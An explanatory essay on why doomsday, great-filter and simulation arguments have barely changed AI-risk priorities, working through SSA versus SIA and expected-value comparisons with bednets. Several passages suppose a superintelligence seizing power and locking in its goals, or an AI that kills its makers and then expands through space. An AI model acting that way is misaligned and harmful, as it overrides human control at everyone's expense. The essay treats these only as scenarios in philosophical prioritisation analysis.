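# Why simulation and anthropic arguments have changed AI strategy so little

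## Crucial considerations and the usual case for working on AI risk

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists as a particular observer at a particular place and time. Its best-known example is the doomsday argument, which holds that our early place among all humans is evidence that few humans will follow. The related simulation argument holds that people like us are quite likely to be living in a computer simulation unless such simulations are rare. Philosophers have debated both for decades. If either is sound, it bears on how much of humanity's future remains and whether anyone alive today can shape it, and much of the effort to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe depends on those questions. Many funders and researchers in that field know the arguments but seem to choose their projects much as they would without them.

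### Crucial considerations and deliberation ladders

The term "crucial consideration" comes from *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in Oxford in July 2014, when he directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute. It means an argument or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, rather than merely adjust it. Bostrom's example is a hiker in a forest who fusses over the exact compass bearing and how much water to pour away to lighten the pack. The hiker then notices that the compass magnet has come loose and the needle may have swung round by any amount, which makes the careful work on the bearing worthless.

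Bostrom worried that crucial considerations come in series, which would be harder to handle than a single one. He called a series that pushes in opposite directions on the same question a deliberation ladder. His example is whether to vote in a national election. One should vote, to put the better candidate in office. But a single vote will almost certainly change nothing, so the time is better spent elsewhere. However, the result affects millions of lives, so even one chance in several million of casting the deciding vote justifies a trip to the polling station. But if the election is close enough for one vote to decide it, about half the voters have picked the wrong candidate, so either the candidates are almost equally good or voters' judgement is almost worthless, which favours staying at home. Bostrom listed ten such steps and saw no reason to think that the series ended there.

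He also worked through a series of considerations about funding nanotechnology, one of which involves AI. A superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could do little about the dangers of superintelligence. It would therefore be better to face superintelligence first, and so to oppose extra money for nanotechnology. The next consideration is that open opposition alienates the scientists whose cooperation one needs, so one should not oppose the money after all. If each new consideration reverses the conclusion, the conclusion a person currently holds is a poor basis for a large decision.

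Bostrom thought that ladders like these are a bigger problem for some aims than for others. A person who wants a healthy family and a decent career can learn what works from the billions of people who have wanted the same. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare for everyone at any time, cares mostly about distant futures and advanced civilisations, which nobody has experienced. The usual case for working on AI risk relies heavily on those distant futures.

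### The case from astronomical waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is an early and influential version of that case. With very advanced technology, the part of the universe that humanity can reach could sustain an enormous number of happy lives. Each year of delay means that a great many of those lives are never lived. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, because a delay forfeits only a tiny part of the future, while a catastrophe can forfeit all of it. They should therefore focus on reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In the 2014 talk he offered this as a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

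A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that it will rain thinks rain is as likely as not. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million lives has an expected value of ten lives saved.

Applied to AI, the case has four premises:

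1. The future could contain a vast number of lives.
2. AI could end that future, or fix its course, and could do so soon.
3. People alive now can change the odds of a good result.
4. Expected value decides between the options.

The fullest defence is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the key priority. They start from how early in history we seem to be. Recorded history covers some 5,000 years, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left. They estimate about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) future lives if humanity lasts only that long and stays on Earth, and about 10³⁶ if it settles the Milky Way.

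Because these scenarios differ by so many powers of ten, the largest one that a person takes at all seriously accounts for nearly all of the expected number of lives. For example, a credence of 0.01% in settling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate. They also run the argument with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, for readers who distrust a conclusion that rests on tiny credences in space settlement.

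A large future matters to the argument only if some effects of what we do now last more than a century or two. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for what they call persistent states, which the world would probably stay in for a very long time once it entered them. Extinction is the obvious one. Another is rule by a superintelligence that has either seized power for itself or been given it by a dictator who wants his ideology to outlive him. Such a ruler could copy itself indefinitely and watch every part of society, so its initial goals might govern everything afterwards. AI could thus "fix" the course of the future without killing anyone.

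Influence is the hardest premise to put a number on, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They report that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1 to 10%. They assume only 0.1% over the coming century, and estimate that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would remove 1% of that risk, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Each $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate of the future's size, a million on the middle one and 100 on the lowest. By comparison, $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives, at roughly $4,000 per life.

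The case depends heavily on the one-in-a-hundred figure, which is close to a guess. The figure also dates from a time when hardly anyone funded such work. Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it was spending less than $30 million a year. A billion dollars presumably achieves less in a more crowded field. Advisers still rely on a looser form of the premise. Fenwick and Qureshi (2025), writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, rank the problem among the world's most pressing and think that promising research and policy could determine whether AI is beneficial or causes an existential catastrophe.

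Longtermists disagree about what follows from the four premises. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Maxipok from a longtermist position. Suppose that a world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also make the whole future 5% worse by locking in authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 and the authoritarian control subtracts 0.05. Maxipok implies that we should choose the world government anyway. The article proposes that we also care about which values and institutions get locked in, which is likely to happen when AI arrives. Both sides of this dispute assume that there is a vast future to influence, and they disagree about how best to influence it.

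### Where anthropic and simulation arguments press

The doomsday and simulation arguments challenge that assumption. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) splits the longtermist case into an empirical claim, that we are in a position to help a very large number of future people in expectation, and a moral claim, that this deserves the focus of our attention. Anthropic and simulation arguments challenge only the empirical claim.

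These arguments challenge different parts of the usual case. The doomsday argument gives a reason to expect a smaller future, and it starts from the observation that opens Greaves and MacAskill's paper, that we seem to be so early. Reasoning about the great filter (the step or steps that stop almost all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space) can also suggest a smaller future, if our own existence makes it likelier that the hard step still lies ahead of us. The simulation argument casts doubt on our place in history, because people in a simulation do not live at the start of a civilisation that will one day fill the universe, even if it looks that way to them. It also casts doubt on our influence. Simulating a civilisation that grew to fill galaxies would need a great deal of computing power, so the simulators may well never let that happen, and what we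 do might then matter mainly through its effects on the simulators.

Carlsmith does not claim that any of this defeats longtermism. He finds it unclear whether simulation arguments block the case or only lower the value of acting on it. The answer depends partly on how probable it is that we are simulated, what else the money could do, and how much weight one gives to small chances of very large effects. He also observes that these objections are among those that philosophically minded members of the movement take most seriously, though the best-known books for the public, Toby Ord's (2020) and MacAskill's (2022), do not feature them prominently.

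Bostrom's own talk has the same gap. Towards the end he listed areas that might hold more crucial considerations. "Simulation stuff" is the second item, and "anthropics" shares a line near the bottom with epistemic humility. In the heading, he called these considerations only candidates, and said some might be components, ideas that would need a further piece before they overturned anything. He did not go into every area, and took insects and the subprocesses of AI systems as his examples. He drew no practical conclusions from simulation or anthropics, though he drew many elsewhere in the talk. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware, somewhat slower progress in AI, faster work on how to control AI, and a lead of years for whichever team gets there first. Where he explained these views, he gave ordinary reasons, such as time to prepare and room to slow down at the end.

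Twelve years later, Bostrom still sets these items aside. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence, and divides the relevant considerations into "mundane" and "arcane". Bostrom counts anthropics and simulation theory as arcane. He calls the arcane considerations "relevant and important" but leaves them out because they are hard to get to grips with and would obscure simpler points. Leaving them out may affect the result. The paper's basic calculation compares a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence with 1,400 years after a successful launch, but Bostrom notes in a footnote that outside the mundane realm the expected lifespan might be infinite in both cases. The comparison would then no longer favour either side.

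### Two ways for an argument to be inert

Here, an argument is inert if nobody has refuted it but it still leaves choices unchanged. This can happen in two different ways, and Greaves and MacAskill's figures are enough to illustrate both.

A donor with $100 can give it to AI safety or to bednets. On the lowest estimate of the future's size, the donation is worth 100 lives if it goes to AI safety and 0.025 if it goes to bednets. Suppose the donor accepts an argument that divides the expected number of future lives by 1,000. AI safety is then worth 0.1 lives, still four times as much as bednets, so the donor has no reason to choose differently and the argument is inert. If the argument instead divides the number by 10,000, AI safety is worth 0.01 lives, less than bednets, and the argument is a crucial consideration. If the donor agrees with every step of this second argument but still gives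 to AI safety, it is inert too, but only because the donor has failed to act on it.

On these figures, the two options break even when the expected number of future lives is 25 billion, about three times the number of people alive today. An argument would have to reduce the main estimate of 10²⁴ by a factor of 40 trillion to reach that point. So someone could believe that humanity's prospects are far smaller than longtermists say and still have no reason to move the money.

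Doubt about the argument further strengthens the case for the original choice. If the donor has a credence of one half in the argument that divides the future by 10,000, the expected value of AI safety is half of 100 plus half of 0.01, or just over 50 lives. The donor would need to be more than 99.98% sure of the argument for bednets to have the higher expected value. This result depends entirely on the premise that the donor should choose by expected value. A critic may call that fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any ordinary certain good. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their treatment of very small probabilities is controversial and that their case may depend on it.

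The example is also more favorable to AI safety than some of the real arguments are. In it, an argument changes only the size of the future. An argument that we are simulated might also change how much influence we have or how much the bednets are worth, and we would then have to redo the calculation.

Philosophy and arithmetic can show whether accepting an argument would change which action is best, but finding out whether it has changed what people do requires looking at grants, research agendas and the reasons people give for them. The two answers can differ, because people can ignore a good reason or act on a bad one. When an argument seems to have had no effect, people's conduct alone doesn't show whether they never considered it or considered it and found that it didn't change the best action. A funder who worked through the doomsday argument and found that AI safety still came out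 ahead would make the same grants as a funder who had never heard of it.

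## The doomsday argument and the size of the future

The usual case for AI safety relies on our living early in history. The doomsday argument treats that early position as evidence against a vast future, because if trillions of trillions of people were going to live, almost none would be born as early as we were.

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first, and the philosopher John Leslie worked it out in detail in the 1990s. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. Bostrom, who doubts that the argument is sound, explained it with two urns in *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, a 2020 episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. One urn holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn, and you draw ball number 7 from it. The chance of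 drawing that ball was one in ten if the urn was the small one and one in a million if it was the large one, so you should now consider the small urn 100,000 times as likely as the large one.

### The premises

The doomsday argument puts people in place of the balls. It has four premises:

1. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, so that is roughly our birth rank, meaning our place in the order of all human births.
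2. Ordinary evidence gives some probability to a final total not far above that number, and some to a vastly larger one.
3. Each of us should reason as if drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live.
4. We should update by Bayes' rule, which means multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the evidence, then rescaling so that the results add up to one.

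The exact birth rank hardly matters, because any rank no larger than either total gives the same answer when we compare the two totals. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) uses 60 billion, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) uses about 50 billion.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA). SSA is the rule that one should reason as if one were drawn at random from all actual observers in one's reference class, which here contains all humans, past and future. Nobody thinks a random draw really took place, but Bostrom told Carroll that we need some rule of this kind to do science. Our measurements put the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, a few observers would measure 2.7 by a local fluke even if the true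 average were 3.1, so the existence of someone who measures 2.7 is no evidence for either figure. Our own measurement counts as evidence only if we assume that we are probably not among the observers misled by a fluke.

Gott's version uses the logic of a confidence interval and needs no prior probabilities. If your rank is equally likely to be anywhere in the order of births, there is a 95% chance that it is not in the first 5%. You can then be 95% confident that the total is at most 20 times your rank, or about 2 trillion people. If every human who ever lives reasons this way from their own rank, 95% of them will be right, whatever the total is.

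### The calculation under SSA and SIA

In Bostrom's example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion (the short future) or 200 trillion (the long future). Suppose the ordinary evidence about nuclear war, asteroids and the like gives the short future a probability of 10% and the long future 90%. Under SSA, the chance of having our birth rank is one in 200 billion if the future is short and one in 200 trillion if it is long, so our rank is 1,000 times as probable in the short future. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1,000 to 9, and the probability of the short future rises from 10% to about 99%.

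The self-indication assumption (SIA), under which your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers with your evidence they contain, gives a different result. Suppose you know only that you are human. The long future contains 1,000 times as many humans as the short one, so SIA multiplies its odds against the short one by 1,000. Then you learn your birth rank. Exactly one person has that rank on either hypothesis, so this update cancels the first and returns you to the prior.

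| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior from ordinary evidence | 10% | 90% |
| SSA, after learning the birth rank | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| SIA, knowing only that one is human | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| SIA, after learning the birth rank | 10% | 90% |

Carlsmith states both rules in terms of *n*, the number of observers in a possible world who have exactly your evidence, and *r*, the number in your reference class. SIA multiplies the prior probability of that world by *n*, while SSA multiplies it by *n*/*r*, the share of the reference class that has your evidence.

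He also illustrates each rule with a story, though he doesn't claim either is literally true. In the SIA story, you are one of many possible people waiting in a hat, and God pulls out as many as he needs. The more people he creates, the better your chance of existing. In the SSA story, God was going to create you anyway, and he makes you a random member of the reference class.

### A ceiling on the expected future

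SSA lowers the probability of a large future in proportion to its size, so a hypothesis with 1,000 times as many people becomes 1,000 times less probable. Carlsmith notes that this makes it hard to raise the expected population just by supposing a larger future.

To see how this works, let *S* be the total number of humans in the short future, *L* the total in the long one, and *p* the prior probability of the short one. After the SSA update, the expected total is

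1 ÷ (*p*/*S* + (1 − *p*)/*L*).

With Bostrom's numbers, the expected total falls from 180 trillion people before the update to 1.98 trillion after it, and the long future contributes 1.78 trillion of those. Making the long future 1,000 times larger raises the prior expectation about 1,000 times, but it raises the long future's contribution after the update only to 1.80 trillion. The total after the update cannot exceed *S*/*p*, or 2 trillion. Under SSA, the enormous populations behind Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate therefore add almost nothing to the expected total.

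The ceiling depends heavily on *p*. In Bostrom's example, someone who starts with only a 0.1% probability of the short future ends up at about 50%, and the ceiling is 200 trillion people.

It also depends on an assumption about our power to avert doom. Suppose a programme would halve the prior probability of the short future, from 10% to 5%. On ordinary reasoning, that adds 10 trillion people to the expected total. If we apply SSA after taking the programme into account, the probability of the long future rises only from 0.9% to 1.9%, which adds about 2 trillion people. The gain stays near 2 trillion however many people the long future contains. If the programme succeeds, we live surprisingly early, so SSA lowers the probability of that outcome as it does for any other large future.

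Someone could instead treat the 99% as a forecast of what happens without the programme, and assume that the programme would still halve the risk. Halving a risk of 99% is then worth about ten times as much as halving a risk of 10%, and the gain grows with the size of the long future. The choice between these treatments depends partly on a dispute in decision theory about whether an action should count as evidence or only as a cause. Some philosophers would choose a policy without using anthropic probabilities.

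Even with the ceiling in place, the donor with $100 may have no reason to switch. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that giving $100 to AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If *p* starts at 10%, that adds about 20 lives to the expected total under SSA, compared with a trillion on their main estimate. AI safety is still 800 times better than bednets, but it becomes worse if their guess about our influence is 1,000 times too high, which is easy to believe. Without SSA, AI safety would still be better on the main estimate even if the guess were a trillion times too high.

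### Two opposite pieces of advice

Someone who accepts a 99% chance of doom could conclude that preventing extinction is more urgent than they had thought. They could also conclude that the long-term future will almost certainly not happen, so they should help people who are alive now.

The choice depends largely on whether the danger will pass. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk of extinction is 15% in every century, humanity can expect to survive for 5.7 more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to 6.7, a gain of one century. If the risk is 1% in every century, removing this century's risk raises the expectation from 99 centuries to 100, the same gain. Surviving this century is astronomically valuable only if the risk then falls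 and stays low. Carlsmith largely agrees that longtermism needs this assumption, and he finds it plausible, especially given what advanced AI might do.

*The Paradox of Doom (2025)*, an economic model of how people value the future, gives another reason for giving up. The risk of human extinction always makes people in the model more impatient, because it is better to consume before the catastrophe. The risk of their own death has a weaker effect, because having children can partly make up for it. A population that takes extinction seriously may therefore invest less in preventing it.

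The doomsday argument cannot settle whether the danger will pass, because it concerns only the total number of people, not when or how humanity ends. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, another 100 billion births would take more than 750 years. A person could be 99% sure of the short future and still expect humanity to get through the arrival of advanced AI unharmed. A slow decline in birth rates could also keep the total small. So even a funder who accepted the whole argument would have no reason from it to favour AI over pandemics or nuclear war.

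### What "doom" means if AI comes after us

The doomsday argument implies that the reference class will soon stop gaining members. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on who counts as a member.

If the reference class contains only biological humans, the prediction is that few more biological humans will live. It does not cover any AI systems or digital minds that come after them. The prediction would come true if an AI killed everyone, but also if people peacefully and gradually gave up their bodies and became digital. The ceiling of 2 trillion would apply to humans alone, and a longtermist who cares equally about digital minds could still expect an enormous future. If the reference class also includes digital minds, SSA lowers the probability of large populations of them too, and they count towards the ceiling.

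Bostrom has shown interest in escaping the doomsday argument by excluding digital copies of human brains from the reference class. Carlsmith thinks it is ad hoc to choose a class because it avoids an unwelcome conclusion, and he complains that nobody has explained what makes one class correct. In his example, God tosses a fair coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads, or ten humans on tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, SSA gives heads a probability of 1 in 11, and if they do not, it gives one half. It seems strange for a belief about a coin to depend on whether you "could have been" a chimpanzee.

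Mogensen is less troubled by this objection because it applies to inductive reasoning in general. Anyone who learns from frequencies has to decide which cases to group together.

Brewer and colleagues think the problem of choosing a reference class mostly goes away if the question determines the class. They compare the species *Homo sapiens* with the genus *Homo*, which also includes our extinct relatives. The chance of being one particular person within the genus equals the share of the genus that is *Homo sapiens*, multiplied by the chance of being that person within the species. The species total cancels out, which leaves one divided by the total for the genus. Doomsday arguments about the two groups are therefore consistent. But the class must not be narrower than the group the question asks about, so someone who asks how many minds of any kind will ever live has to count AI successors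 and cannot avoid the penalty by leaving them out.

A wider reference class can still give a more hopeful answer about its own future, though this offers little comfort to someone who cares mainly about humans. Our rank is higher among all members of *Homo* than among *Homo sapiens*, and higher again among all animals, so a larger total for the class becomes less surprising.

### Choosing between SSA and SIA

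The standard objection to SSA is that it produces absurd confidence about chance events. In one of Carlsmith's versions of God's coin toss, you are the only person God has created so far, you have a red jacket, and God is about to toss a fair coin. He will create a million more people, in blue jackets, if it lands tails and nobody else if it lands heads. Under SSA, you should be about a million to one confident of heads, because tails would make you a very unusual member of the reference class. The doomsday argument has the same structure, with ordinary evidence about extinction in place of the coin.

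Carlsmith then gives a more extreme example, in which a boulder is rolling towards a puppy and you firmly resolve to create a trillion people unless it swerves. SSA implies that you should now expect the boulder to swerve. If that is absurd, we should also doubt the SSA calculation that made an effort to save humanity look likely to fail because success would lead to so many people.

Brewer and colleagues keep the SSA penalty and accept some odd results. Critics complain that it would badly mislead a few people in unusual positions, such as the last survivor of a global disaster, who would get a reason to think that the past population was small. They reply that every statistical method misleads the few people who get unusual data, and that a real survivor would have far better evidence about the past anyway. They also argue that SIA's boost to large populations appears only if we leave our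 birth rank out of what we know about ourselves, and that including it cancels the boost and leaves the original penalty unchanged. The dispute over the doomsday argument is therefore still open in 2026.

SIA also has an absurd consequence, known as the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose two physical theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies that the universe contains a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. Physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still think the larger one a million times more probable.

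If SIA favours worlds with more observers like us without limit, it makes us certain that the universe contains infinitely many, but gives no way to choose among infinite universes. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates an endless line of people. On heads, one in every million wears a red jacket, and on tails, everyone does. If you have a red jacket, tails looks like the obvious guess, but the SIA formula is undefined because the number of people with your evidence is infinite either way. The SSA formula also fails, because it divides one infinity by another.

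Carlsmith nevertheless prefers SIA. He thinks both rules make people presumptuous, but that SSA is worse. If we knew that Earth sat at the centre of a finite universe, SSA would make us confident that the universe was small before anyone had looked. He finds confidence about cosmology easier to accept than confidence about a coin nobody has tossed. SIA also doesn't need a reference class.

Another of his reasons, which he takes from Stuart Armstrong, is that SSA treats killing people differently from never creating them. Suppose God creates ten people in darkness, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he kills the people in blue, and if it lands tails, he kills the person in red. If you survive, both SIA and SSA give a 10% chance that your jacket is red. If God instead tosses the coin first and never creates the people he would have killed, SIA still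 gives 10%, but SSA gives 50%. It is hard to see why this change should affect the probability that your jacket is red.

Carlsmith doubts that a better theory will entirely avoid SIA's bad results, since the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning is close to reasoning that seems right in smaller cases. But he is cautious about applying SIA to the real world, mainly because of the infinities. SIA also supports a separate prediction of late extinction, based on our failure to see alien civilisations.

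According to *Against Self-Location* (2024), the doomsday argument relies on probabilities, not fixed by any physical process, about who or where one is. The paper argues that rationality permits such probabilities but does not require them. If so, a funder who ignores the doomsday argument is not making a mistake.

A person who cannot decide between the rules could average their results. With 10% credence in SSA and 90% in SIA, the probability of the short future in Bostrom's example rises from 10% to about 19%. The expected number of people falls only from 180 trillion to about 162 trillion, because SIA leaves the large future as probable as before. Carlsmith warns that averaging may be too simple for this kind of uncertainty. If averaging is right, SSA could greatly reduce the expected size of the future only for someone almost certain of SSA.

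### Mogensen's argument from importance

Mogensen thinks that the original doomsday argument fails but that a similar argument works even if we accept SIA. His version starts from how important we seem to be. A person's importance is the largest expected difference that any action open to them would make to the total value of human history. If this is the period in which humanity either destroys itself or becomes safe, people alive now are far more important than almost anyone who comes later.

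He assumes that 10 billion people live during the dangerous period and that nobody else is as important as they are. These people make up 10% of everyone who ever lives if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Under SSA, we are therefore 1,000 times as likely to be this important if humanity dies out soon. Someone who started with a 5% probability of early extinction should raise it to 98%.

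SIA would normally cancel such a shift, but Mogensen argues that it does not do so here. SIA makes the long future 1,000 times more probable. But each of us also knows "I am here now", at a place and time that exactly one person occupies whether the future is short or long. Under SSA, that knowledge favours the short future by a factor of 1,000, which cancels SIA's boost. It also implies that we were born before anyone who exists only if the future is long. Learning our exact birth rank therefore adds nothing, which is why he rejects the original argument. But "I am here now" does not imply that we are more important than the people who come later, so our importance is new evidence, and SIA's boost is no longer available to cancel its effect.

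This depends on how one states SIA. Carlsmith's formula counts the people who share all of one's evidence, including evidence of importance. On Mogensen's assumptions, both futures contain the same number of such people, so the formula leaves the prior unchanged, without the extra shift. Mogensen gets his result by updating on the evidence one piece at a time and using SIA to cancel the effect of only one piece.

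If his argument works, we can still avoid the conclusion by giving up the belief that we are important. We would then have to believe that we can hardly affect the risk of extinction, because with so many lives at stake even a tiny influence would make us extremely important. Mogensen compares us to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid come in. Supposing that the risk never falls would not help, because at 15% a century extinction within 3,000 years is more than 99% likely, which is another form of doom.

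This escape damages the usual case for reducing extinction risk as much as the doom it avoids would. It preserves the vast future but gives up the premise that people alive now can change the odds, so $100 would no longer buy even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk. Mogensen leans towards accepting that we have very little influence, but he does not know whether reducing extinction risk would then stop being a priority.

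## The great filter and what our existence says about AI

SIA cancels the effect of our birth rank, which defeats the doomsday argument. But combined with the fact that we have detected no alien civilizations, SIA leads to a different prediction of doom.

Astronomers can see more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old, and no civilisation has visibly spread from any of them. This is the evidence for the great filter, which the economist Robin Hanson named in the 1990s. The filter could lie behind us, for example because life almost never starts, or ahead of us, because civilisations like ours almost never settle other stars.

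In a 2010 blog post, *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson measured the filter in powers of ten. If it stops all but one star in 10²⁰, and a tenth of those 20 powers of ten is still ahead of us, our chance of spreading is only about 1 in 100. So even a small remaining part of the filter would be very bad news.

### Grace's argument for a late filter

Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) gives a reason to think that much of the filter lies ahead. SIA favours hypotheses with more observers like us, and a late filter lets many more civilisations reach our stage than an early one does.

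Suppose the silence shows that only one planet in a million produces a civilisation that spreads, and suppose we think an early filter is as likely as a late one.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planets | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 1 | 1,000 |
| Civilisations that go on to spread | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of spreading from our stage | 100% | 0.1% |
| Prior probability | 50% | 50% |
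| Probability under SIA | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The update lowers our chance of spreading from just over 50% to about 0.2%. Half of that 0.2% comes from the small remaining chance that the filter was early, and half from the chance of getting through a late one.

Rejecting SIA may not avoid a higher estimate of extinction risk. *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reprints the abstract of Grace's honours thesis, which applied three rival principles of anthropic reasoning to the filter. All three raised the risk of extinction, although SSA gave different results for some parameters. The table shows how SSA's result can depend on the choice of reference class. If the class contains only civilisations at our stage, all its members are in our position whichever filter is real, so SSA leaves the odds even. If it also contains the vast population of the civilisation that spreads, we are again surprisingly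 early, and SSA favours the late filter by almost 1,000 to 1.

Hanson had rejected the doomsday argument because he accepted SIA. In *Very Bad News*, he wrote that Grace's argument had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and made him far more eager to improve refuges where some people could survive a global disaster.

*SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument ignores time, even though we know roughly how old the galaxy is. What we can infer from the galaxy's silence depends on when other civilisations arose. If nearly all of them reached our stage at about the same time as we did, the sky would look empty even if most were about to spread. The argument therefore works only if many civilisations reached our stage long enough ago for us to see the results.

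### Which AI disasters could be the filter

Grace pointed out that the kind of AI people in AI safety usually fear most cannot be the late filter that explains why other civilisations are silent. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space, using planets and stars for its own purposes, would be as visible as any other expanding civilisation. It would have got through the filter even though its makers had not. Hanson accepted the point and extended it to descendants whose values differ from ours and to "grey goo", a fast-spreading swarm of self-copying nanomachines.

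Grace's argument should therefore make us less worried about an AI that takes over and expands. Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that something from Earth will spread through space, and that in half of those cases it will be an AI that has killed us. The update lowers the chance of that takeover from 25% to 0.1%. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) reports that Grace similarly concluded that SIA and the filter together should lower our credence in AI powerful enough for interstellar travel.

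An AI disaster could be the filter only if it left behind nothing that spread visibly through space. For example, an AI could kill everyone and then break down, or have goals it could satisfy without leaving Earth. People could also use AI to design a pandemic, or an automated system could start a nuclear war. Pandemics and nuclear war are both on Hanson's list of candidates, along with slow-spreading grey goo, sudden extreme climate change, hostile aliens and a totalitarian regime that ends growth. AI might help such a regime stay in power permanently.

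Any of these would have to stop 999 civilisations in 1,000 to account for the late filter in the table by itself. A danger that one in ten escapes reduces the number of civilisations only tenfold, so something else would have to reduce it another hundredfold. Hanson also doubted that such disasters would destroy all advanced life on Earth, since other primates or mammals might evolve intelligence again.

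A funder who accepted the argument would have reason to move money from controlling superintelligence to preventing pandemics, nuclear war and permanent dictatorship. Hanson wanted more and better refuges, and an end to broadcasts aimed at aliens. But if a late filter stops 999 civilisations in 1,000, many of them presumably built refuges too, and some must have thought of this argument. Ordinary precautions would then be unlikely to save us. Hanson still thought almost all of the filter was most likely behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, though he was unwilling to risk our future on that.

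The argument is much less likely to move money out of longtermism altogether. In the example, it makes a future in which something spreads from Earth about 250 times less probable. If the value of AI safety falls by the same factor, $100 spent on it still saves the equivalent of 0.4 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, compared with 0.025 if spent on bednets.

### Models of expanding civilisations

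The physicist Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord put the dates into the calculation. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, model a universe in which some civilisations expand in all directions at a steady speed and fill every galaxy they reach. The model has three unknowns:

- *γ* is the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear.
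- *q* is the fraction of them that go on to expand.
- *v* is the speed of expansion, as a fraction of the speed of light.

An expanding civilisation fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of its speed, *v*. The share of space still empty today is therefore e^(−*γqv*³*s*), where *s* depends on the age of the universe and on when planets formed. Civilisations like ours can appear only in empty space, so SIA weights each combination of values by *γ* times that share.

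Olson and Ord have almost no idea how large *γ* is, so they spread their credence evenly over many powers of ten, using a prior density proportional to 1/*γ*. This cancels the *γ* in the SIA weight, and integrating the remaining term over *γ* gives 1/(*qv*³*s*). SIA therefore divides the prior for *q* by *q* and the prior for *v* by *v*³, because civilisations like ours have more room if few civilisations expand or if they expand slowly.

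This rule gives Grace's result for a prior like Grace's. If *q* is equally likely to be 1 or 0.001, dividing by *q* favours the low value by 1,000 to 1. But someone who spreads their credence evenly over values of *q* from 1% to 100% only lowers their estimate of the chance of expansion from about 50% to about 21%. The near-certainty of doom in the table comes largely from giving a very severe late filter a prior probability of one half.

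Olson and Ord also show that the update applies separately to every independent obstacle that all civilisations must face. If a civilisation has to survive its first pandemic weapons and its first advanced AI before it can expand, SIA raises the estimated risk from both, but not from dangers peculiar to Earth. Because *q* measures only whether expansion happens, the model would count an AI that killed its makers and then expanded as a success.

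Their prediction about speed offers a partial test. If you start out thinking that top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light are equally likely, SIA makes you 99.9% confident of the lower one. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to another star, aims for 20%, so Olson and Ord expect it to meet unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds start to look practical, that would also discredit the reasoning behind the gloomy prediction about survival. A thorough search of the sky that found no expanding civilisations would reverse the update on speed but not the one on survival. Only our own successful expansion would reverse that, and by then we would no longer need the warning.

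*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson and three co-authors, 2021) offers a more hopeful explanation of the silence. We seem to have arrived implausibly early in the history of the universe, unless planets stay habitable for only a limited time and our evolution involved fewer than two "hard steps", meaning ones that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. "Loud" civilisations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, would explain our earliness. They will fill the universe fairly soon, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared before they arrived.

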